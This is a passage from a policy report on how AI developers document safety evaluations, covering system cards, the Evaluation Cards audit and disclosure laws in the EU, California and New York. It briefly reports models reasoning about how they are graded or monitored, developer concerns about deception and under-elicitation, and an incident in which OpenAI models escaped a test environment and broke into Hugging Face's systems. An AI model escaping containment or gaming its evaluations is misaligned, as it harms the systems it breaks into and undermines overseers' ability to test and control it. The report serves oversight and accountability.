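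SecureBio also reported that it received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. STREAM asks developers to state how long they had to consider the results before release, and readers can calculate that from these dates. OpenAI had the preliminary findings for 18 days and the final report for four, although the preliminary findings had already prompted a change to the model.

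Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR of the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. METR's observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. By the time the card appeared, METR had published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic based on much more internal information. METR refers readers to that assessment instead, so anyone relying on the card alone would get METR's older and less informed view.

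Some companies have only recently started to publish detailed reports. According to *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Earlier Grok models had too little documentation for readers to compile a list of missing details like the one for o3.

### What result would have changed the answer?

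OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage that Turner quotes, that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result on one of the GPT-6.2 tests. In that test, the company Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out without guidance. The project, which would take weeks in a real laboratory, required the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its findings. The model also had to operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes.

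That is better than saying nothing, and it is understandable for a new kind of test. But without a threshold, OpenAI can't cite a low score on the test as evidence that the model is below Critical.

Anthropic's decisions on CB-2, its threshold for help with new types of weapon, have a similar gap. Graders had estimated 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure for Mythos 5.2 was 15, nearly 80% higher, and Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for both models. No team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That supports the decision, but it doesn't show what number would have crossed the threshold, which is what Mowshowitz asked.

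Anthropic did explain its reasoning in words. In its September card for Opus 5.5, it wrote that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, it again described poor judgement, such as citing only superficially relevant research and overestimating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Readers therefore know what kind of improvement would count, but not how many of the weaknesses a model would have to overcome or who would decide that it had.

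A reason of this kind can be correct and still give little warning. Mowshowitz doubted that the method would predict when someone would find a way around these weaknesses.

Developers can also change their thresholds, as Google DeepMind did. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

On automated AI research, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz used that estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. METR and Anthropic may not have measured quite the same thing, but because Anthropic gave a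 number, critics had a specific claim to dispute, which they lacked for CB-2.

A published threshold does not settle how a model is classified if the developer can set it aside afterwards. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, using a version without the usual safety training. It scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

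Both objections are plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that looked bad. But a test with simulated targets has that weakness whatever the score. If a high score can't show that a model has reached the threshold, it is unclear what the test was meant to detect. Readers could judge this better if Anthropic had stated before the test how much it would rely on a high score.

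### The reasons developers give

Of the reasons for leaving information out of a report, safety is the hardest for outsiders to assess. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get secret or new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. It withheld their specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. But it published the number of experts, their instructions and their verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this kind of open-ended thinking.

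A developer has less to hide when its model performs poorly, though one usable idea among many poor ones would justify secrecy. OpenAI's published instructions told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts, like an attacker with no specialist knowledge who is searching for ideas. The result is therefore some evidence about that kind of attacker, but much weaker evidence about a trained biologist who knows what to ask.

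Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads) because recent models score near the maximum. Dropping them spares readers scores that no longer distinguish between models, but it also removes a way to notice if a later model gets worse. It would be worth including a short statement that the new model still passes the old tests.

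Developers sometimes leave out a result because readers might misunderstand it. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card to remove a chart comparing how often models reasoned about the way they would be graded or monitored. It said it wanted to reduce confusion, and added examples of the reasoning. On the same day, it made the card more cautious by expanding its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

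OpenAI recorded these changes and their dates in a public log. The log also includes a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test. The correction shows that a major developer can publish a faulty result, which is one reason to give outsiders enough detail to find such errors.

### Why length is a poor guide

Model reports are now very long. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model cards and system cards. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. The average across all 22 documents is only about 21,600 words, so the higher figure presumably excludes the model cards, which are shorter.

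Anthropic's reports are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest report in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. That is still shorter than the average system card.

Much of a safety report's length comes from the number of subjects it covers. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has 40 pages on general capabilities, such as coding and office work, 27 on the model's welfare, 16 on chemical and biological tests, and 14 on cybersecurity. A reader concerned about biological weapons might learn as much from a 30-page report that included the same 16 pages.

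The order of a report can matter to readers with little time. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI placed the tests for its most serious risks after 70 pages on other subjects. In the GPT-6.2 card, according to Turner, the biology section runs from page 7 to page 22. Readers are more likely to reach the tests in the second card, though placing them earlier doesn't make them better documented.

Safety reports include some of the expected material as a record. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) tries to skip the parts that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but contain no surprises. These parts could become important after an accident, when investigators want to know what the developer had checked. Until then, they make it harder to notice that the developer hasn't stated what result would be worrying for a test elsewhere in the document.

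The missing details would barely lengthen the reports. Anthropic could state in one sentence what feasibility score in its CB-2 exercise would be worrying. Deciding on that score is much harder, which may explain its absence better than a lack of space.

Longer reports are also no easier to compare across companies. Campsie and colleagues found that some reports contain dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and that developers who use the same benchmark may run it with different tools or on different subsets of the questions. Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and data change. It reran tests on some older models for comparison, but may have used later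 versions than it originally tested.

Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing each report to the size of a trading card. Their website covers 28 models from nine developers, including the Chinese models Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek. The cards are much easier to compare than the full reports, but a summary that short can easily leave out test conditions. For example, the card for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3. The model got that score with the provider adapter, and its score on the standard setup was far lower.

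## How well are published evaluation results documented overall?

The safety reports of a few large companies are a small part of the public record. Thousands of other test results appear on leaderboards (public rankings of models), in research papers and on company blogs. In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues audited 101,955 of these results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives the total as 101,843, but the findings use 101,955.

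Almost all the results lacked basic information about how the test was run. Some of that information may exist in documents that nobody copied into the database, so the audit probably makes reporting look worse than it is. The benchmarks range from mathematics and coding to safety, so the findings apply to evaluation reporting in general, not just to tests for catastrophic risks.

### Gathering and matching the results

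The scores come from Every Eval Ever, the public database where Batzner and colleagues keep both conflicting LLaMA scores. Some contributors use programs that convert the logs of three common harnesses into a shared format. Others copy scores from leaderboards and papers, or submit their own results. The database accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude many existing results. Contributors leave missing settings blank instead of guessing likely values.

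A single model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The matching software first looks for the exact name in a table of known names. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes some common endings, such as those marking a compressed copy of a model. Names that still don't match are kept and flagged for a person to review.

The software also separates results that are in the same record. For example, one record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and their average. The software stores the five scores separately and labels the average as a summary, so the average isn't counted as a sixth test.

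Each score also needs a label that specifies how it was calculated, because one metric name can cover several calculations. Batzner and colleagues compared two ways of calculating perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for Llama-2-7B. The same predictions gave a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand, and report that the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. No whole number of names out of 200 gives any of these percentages, so some names were presumably left out of the count. The samples also came from the data used to develop the matching rules, so the software may make more mistakes on new data.

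The errors in benchmark names matter most. If the software merges two different benchmarks, it can make organisations appear to disagree when they measured different things. If it splits one benchmark into two, it can hide that two organisations reported results on the same test.

### Four signals

Reuel and colleagues calculate four measures they call signals. The reproducibility signal flags a result if its record lacks a setting needed to rerun the test. In June they required two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

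Completeness measures how much of a 28-field form is filled in for each benchmark. The fields include the benchmark's purpose, the source of its questions and its known limitations. A filled field counts as 1 and a blank one as 0, while a field with several parts can earn a fraction. If *s*(*f*, *b*) is the score of field *f* for benchmark *b*, the benchmark's completeness is:

*C*(*b*) = (1/28) Σ *s*(*f*, *b*)

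Provenance covers who reported a result (the developer, an independent party or both together) and whether anyone else reported it. It also includes a list of risks associated with the benchmark.

The comparability signal flags large differences between scores for the same model, benchmark and metric:

(highest score − lowest score)/(range of the metric) > 0.05

The cut-off is therefore 5 percentage points for a score out of 100%. The software applies it to scores from different setups used by one party and to scores from different parties.

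The table gives the main findings. A "combination" is one model, benchmark and metric, including the part of the benchmark tested.

| Finding | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 50,461 combinations | 48,698 (96.5%) |
| Median completeness | 635 benchmarks | 10.7% |
| Only one party reported a result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than 5% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric | 94 (51.9%) |
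| Basic settings filled in developers' records | 180 pairs reported by both sides | 0.0% |
| Basic settings filled in third parties' records | The same 180 pairs | 16.6% |

Reuel and colleagues do not treat the signals as grades and set no passing score, partly out of concern that complete documentation could be mistaken for rigorous testing.

### What the missing settings mean

At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of combinations. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 93% lacked both. For agents, the evaluation plan and the limits were missing in every case. Those limits can decide the result, as a tight token budget would have done on Zero Energy.

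The 96.5% includes some results for which temperature and output length may not matter. When a harness scores a multiple-choice test by comparing probabilities, the model generates no text, so neither setting is relevant. The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind the audit and the database, exempts such tests from both requirements in the newer definition in *How the four signals are computed*.

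Even a record with both settings may not contain enough information to repeat a test. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three older models and compared the answers with those published by HELM, a project that runs many models through a common harness. On a benchmark about matching product descriptions, the same instructions produced a completely different set of 1,000 examples because an update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which the harness drew its sample.

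On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's instructions specified a temperature of zero and a limit of 20 tokens, which would satisfy the June check. But the published answers from one model, Pythia, were blank and scored zero, while its answers in the rerun were not blank and earned some marks. In the original run, each answer had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. The original run had probably used a different company's service, but the main record didn't include that detail.

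The EvalEval Coalition now checks eight items, including the harness version, the part of the test used and the number of attempts an agent had. In November 2026, its homepage, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reported that 78% of results lacked at least one applicable item, out of 134,652 combinations. The fall from 96.5% is not good evidence that reporting has improved, because the collection had grown to more than two and a half times its earlier size and the new definition is looser in some respects. For example, a record can now omit temperature if it gives another setting that affects randomness.

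### Are the details unpublished or just uncaptured?

The audit can't show whether a blank field means that nobody published the detail or that the database's contributors did not capture the document containing it. In May 2026, 71% of the test runs in Every Eval Ever came through one organisation, alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so the way alphaXiv records its results can strongly affect the overall figures.

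Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of records did not identify the service used to run the model. When they gave each of the 31 reporting formats equal weight, the average share of missing entries was 73%, which is still a serious gap. The 98% figure is higher partly because of how a few very large sources report their results.

The comparison between developers and third parties has a similar weakness. The developers' average of 0.0% across 180 pairs, against 16.6% for third parties, could mean that developers disclose much less, but it could also arise if the programs that copied their scores never collected the settings. This may have happened with scores taken from LLM Stats, a website that gathers scores from many sources. Batzner and colleagues' list of what their program copies from the site includes scores, links to sources and prices, but not temperature or output length. Results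 converted from harness logs are more likely to include settings, because the harness records them automatically.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what developers choose to publish. But someone using only this database would lack the settings needed to rerun the developers' tests, and would seldom have the settings for the third parties' tests.

The median completeness of 10.7%, equivalent to three filled fields out of 28, is even harder to interpret. Much of the information for the form comes from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that uses a language model to write a standard description of a benchmark from its paper and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% completeness and the rest averaged 11%.

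Two-thirds of the benchmarks have no matching description, so the median mostly reflects that group. If the system produced equally full descriptions for another 110 or so benchmarks, the median would rise to roughly 90%, even if their creators published nothing new. The 10.7% median therefore reflects how many benchmarks have a matching description more than how well their creators documented them.

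Other audits suggest that the gaps in reporting are real, even if their size is uncertain. Pattnayak and Bhatia, in *ReproEvalCard*, examined 55 papers about systems that combine language models with other steps, such as document search. Controls on randomness were missing from 75% of them. This audit started from the papers, so it was less affected by details being lost when someone copies a score into a database. But it looked at different systems and settings, so its 75% is not a corrected version of the 96.5% figure. The manual grading of frontier safety reports also found that elicitation details were often missing.

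### How often do organisations disagree?

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, readers have only one party's result and no other to check it against. Cost may be part of the reason. Batzner and colleagues estimated that repeating all the tests then in their database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, excluding the extra cost of testing agents.

Developers were the only ones to report results for 15.1% of agentic benchmarks, 12.5% of general benchmarks and 0.8% of safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety is little reassurance about frontier risk, because outsiders can run public safety benchmarks but not private tests such as Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons.

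The remaining 1.8%, about 900 pairs, have results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement for these pairs, 7.2% and 51.9%, and describe them as equivalent, although the two rates measure different things.

The 7.2% figure means that about 65 of those 900 or so pairs had a large difference on at least one metric. The audit found only 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric. Each group belongs to one pair, so at least 700 pairs had no comparable scores and could not count as disagreements. In these pairs, perhaps one organisation reported accuracy and another used a different metric.

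The 51.9% is the share of those 181 groups that have a large difference. A pair can have several metrics, so about 65 pairs can contain 94 disagreements. The 51.9% rate is more useful to a reader who wants to know how often two scores on the same metric differ. But it comes from a small group of results that may not be typical, because popular models are the most likely to be tested by several organisations.

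Some of the disagreements may also be due to chance, because the 5% cut-off does not account for sampling error. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. If two organisations each tested the same model on a different random set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.7 points. Their scores would then differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, even with identical methods. With 1,000 questions each, that would happen about once in 200 comparisons.

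Organisations that use the same benchmark often ask the same questions, so the only chance variation is in the model's answers from run to run. A fairer test would compare each difference with its own margin of error.

The fixed cut-off can also miss important differences. Scores of 94% and 98% count as agreement, although the first implies three times as many errors.

The largest gaps between reported scores are too large to be due to chance, and must come from the setup, the processing of the results or a mistake in matching. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% in one source and 12.0% in another.

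In another of the audit's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro in one organisation's results and 61.8% in another's. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't specify the size, so the audit may have mistakenly matched results from two different models.

Even the number of disagreements on MMLU-Pro is unclear. Reuel and colleagues write that six models had large differences between organisations, but a screenshot of their tool shows 82 out of 172. The two counts presumably group the results differently. The November homepage gives a newer overall rate of 21% but not the number of groups used to calculate it, so this rate can't be compared with either 7.2% or 51.9%.

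### What policy readers asked for

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who use evaluation results. Their abstract gives the number as 10, but their list of participants has 12 entries. Five had policy roles, and three of them also ran or led evaluations at government agencies. The other two were an assistant to a European politician and the head of policy at a non-profit.

All the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a result, and all wanted clear conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. They were also the main group to ask whether a score was documented well enough to interpret for a particular decision. Technical evaluators were more concerned with the exact settings and scoring rules.

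The tool therefore presents the same data to researchers as a list of missing settings and to policymakers as a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Participants generally liked the tool, and one said it would save a lot of time. But the researchers had recruited them through their own networks. Most participants lived in North America, and none was described as working for a regulator. The interviews are a reasonable source of design ideas, but weak evidence that the tool would help a regulator make better decisions.

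The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* advises readers to check who produced the results in each subject, to seek confirmation where only the developer has reported any, and not to treat a missing result as evidence of safety. This advice is sensible, but the guide goes too far when it describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made", because a blank field can't show whether the omission was intentional.

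The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* describes the record for Claude Opus 4.7, which had 39 results, 12 from Anthropic and 27 from third parties. Only 14 of the 39 had a fully documented setup. Third parties must have produced at least 13 of the other 25, because Anthropic reported only 12 results in total. A policymaker who blamed Anthropic for the model's low documentation score would therefore be wrong about at least half of the gaps.

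## What do laws and government agreements require developers to disclose?

Disclosure rules are recent and apply mainly to the few companies that train the largest models. No law requires a leaderboard entry to list every evaluation setting. The European Union's rules, set out in its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice, are the most demanding, and its regulator has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six American companies have also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

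The table sets out the main terms. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | What it must say about test methods | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | A detailed description of evaluation strategies, with results, criteria and metrics | Ready at release, then kept up to date | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
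| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed its safety chapter | The AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary | Tasks, scoring, elicitation and human comparisons, with at least five random samples per test | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The public | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third parties | By release | $1 million per violation |
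| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same companies | The public | Similar summaries | By release, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | A committee of the company's board | Nothing specific | Outside auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide models with systemic risk, meaning models whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

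The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, that includes "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies", with the results, criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its red-teaming in detail. The annex does not define "detailed" or mention the number of questions, the safeguards in place or a human baseline. The public has no right to see this documentation. Under Article 53, which Better Regulation reproduces, the provider gives it to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that oversees these models) and to national authorities when they ask.

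The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is far more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. According to CSET, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, so the company won't have to prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

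Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office that includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each test, the report must describe the tasks, how the company ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across model versions and settings. Requiring all relevant results fills a gap in STREAM, which covers only the tests that a developer chooses to report.

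The Code also addresses the three omissions that Reed and colleagues identified in the reports from spring 2025. A signatory must describe its elicitation and supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This last requirement is looser than STREAM's, because a company could name a condition such as "someone finds a reliable way round our classifiers" without saying what test score would be alarming. However, the Code separately requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

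Five random samples will usually reveal a common fault but often miss a rare one. In the invented troubleshooting test used earlier to illustrate STREAM, the model refused 33 of 120 questions. Five random samples from that test would include at least one refusal about 80% of the time, so the AI Office would probably notice that safeguards had lowered the score. If the grader had marked six of the 120 answers wrongly, five samples would include at least one of these errors only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples if it has doubts.

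The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the Code as requiring elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match what likely attackers could do and how people will use the model. Examples include extra computing time, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. A signatory would therefore struggle to defend a claim to have ruled out a capability if it had tested the model in only one standard setup. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, which would show whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to.

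Under the Code's standard for rigour, a test needs internal validity (it measures what it is supposed to measure), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. The Code's examples of evidence for internal validity include adequate sample sizes and checks of statistical significance. Its examples for reproducibility include giving the AI Office the test data and code. Of the five sets of rules, the Code comes closest to requiring enough information to repeat a test, although only the regulator could repeat it.

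Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories may go without one if the model is already proven comparably safe to another, or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Signatories that use either exception must justify it in the Model Report.

Under these deadlines, the AI Office may have to wait up to three weeks after a model's release to see how the company tested it. The office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include documentation of the tests.

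After release, the company must update the report if something undermines its case, such as new tools for the model, more computing power per answer or evidence that a test was invalid. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months and include a log of the changes. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. A company with a thin public report may therefore still be complying with the Code, because the AI Office may hold a fuller version.

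### What the EU can now enforce

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date, the AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

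The powers over general-purpose models started on time, though the EU delayed other rules in 2026 through a package of amendments to the Act called the AI Omnibus. 高 reports that the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, moved to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028.

Under an older grace period, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models whose reports Reed and colleagues graded, so regulators would find it hard to punish the gaps in those reports even now.

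The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Larger companies face a higher limit, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe as much as €600 million. The fines cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator as well as breaches of the duties themselves. Vague answers can also lead the Commission to test a model itself, which Article 92 allows if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies.

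The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to evaluate models and manage risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and that they went to more than 30 providers, with one set of questions on safety and another on copyright. A request is not a finding of fault, and no public ruling yet establishes how much detail Annex XI requires.

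Ten days later, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Regnier was exaggerating, because the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. Others doubt that the AI Office can use the powers it does have. The New York Times found that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That is little more than one for each provider that received a request, though not all of those providers have models with systemic risk.

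Another weakness became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk reports that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before a release. A provider must document the tests it ran, but the Act may not cover what happened during them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

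### California and New York

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses third parties. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The law does not mention prompts, scaffolds, sample sizes or baselines.

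Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The law does not require a company to summarise its tests for bias or bad medical advice, or to use third-party evaluators. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the company can comply by saying so.

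The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, a small sum for large developers, which by definition have revenue above $500 million. But the law makes a large developer's own promises enforceable by requiring it to follow the framework it publishes. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Both provisions give developers a reason to draft cautiously. The attorney general can enforce a promise to run specific tests much more easily than a promise to run "appropriate evaluations."

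In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said this model had not shown that ability, though it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive one. Outsiders disputed both the framework's wording and the strength of OpenAI's tests, which they could not fully examine.

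The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep those records for five years after a model's last use. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act relies on a published framework and summaries, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones.

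New York's law remains stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. But a company that meets California's requirements for disclosing test methods will have to add little to meet New York's.

The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. A budget bill included a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes a White House proposal to replace state AI laws with federal standards. The proposal had not been enacted as of July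 2026, when AGORA collected its copy. A proposal or an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, which at the full rate would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

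### The White House Accord

Five days after the senators introduced their bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

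The Accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. SpaceX has replaced xAI among those companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. No date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

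None of the four layers specifies what a company must publish about a test. An auditor might confirm to the board that a company ran its biological evaluations as planned, without anyone outside learning how many questions there were or whether the model refused to answer them. A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models is also voluntary, and in September ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump asking for the framework to be released.

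Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The Accord also does not rule out an auditor assessing controls that they helped a company design. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the gap is plain from the Accord's text.

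Supporters of self-regulation see the Accord more favourably. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

An earlier voluntary agreement shows how hard such promises are to enforce. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Google promised governments that they would be open about how they tested and managed severe risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without publishing its safety tests at the same time. Google had called the March version experimental and published its documentation later. It maintained that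 it was keeping its commitments, and no regulator or court was responsible for settling the dispute.

### What a vague description would satisfy

Suppose a large developer publishes these three sentences about an imaginary model:

"We tested the model for biological risk on public and internal benchmarks, using strong elicitation. It scored below our threshold of concern. An outside expert reviewed the findings, and we consider the risk acceptable."

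The table gives a plausible reading of how the description would fare. A regulator or court could take a stricter or looser view.

| Rule | Is the description enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mostly | It summarises an assessment and its result and mentions a third party. The company should add what the expert did and what other steps its framework required. |
| AI Act, Annex XI | No | It gives no metric, score or criterion, and no account of the test's limitations. |
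| Code of Practice | No | It also lacks the tasks, scoring, elicitation methods, human comparison and random samples. |
| White House Accord | Not applicable | The company could keep its commitments without publishing any description. |

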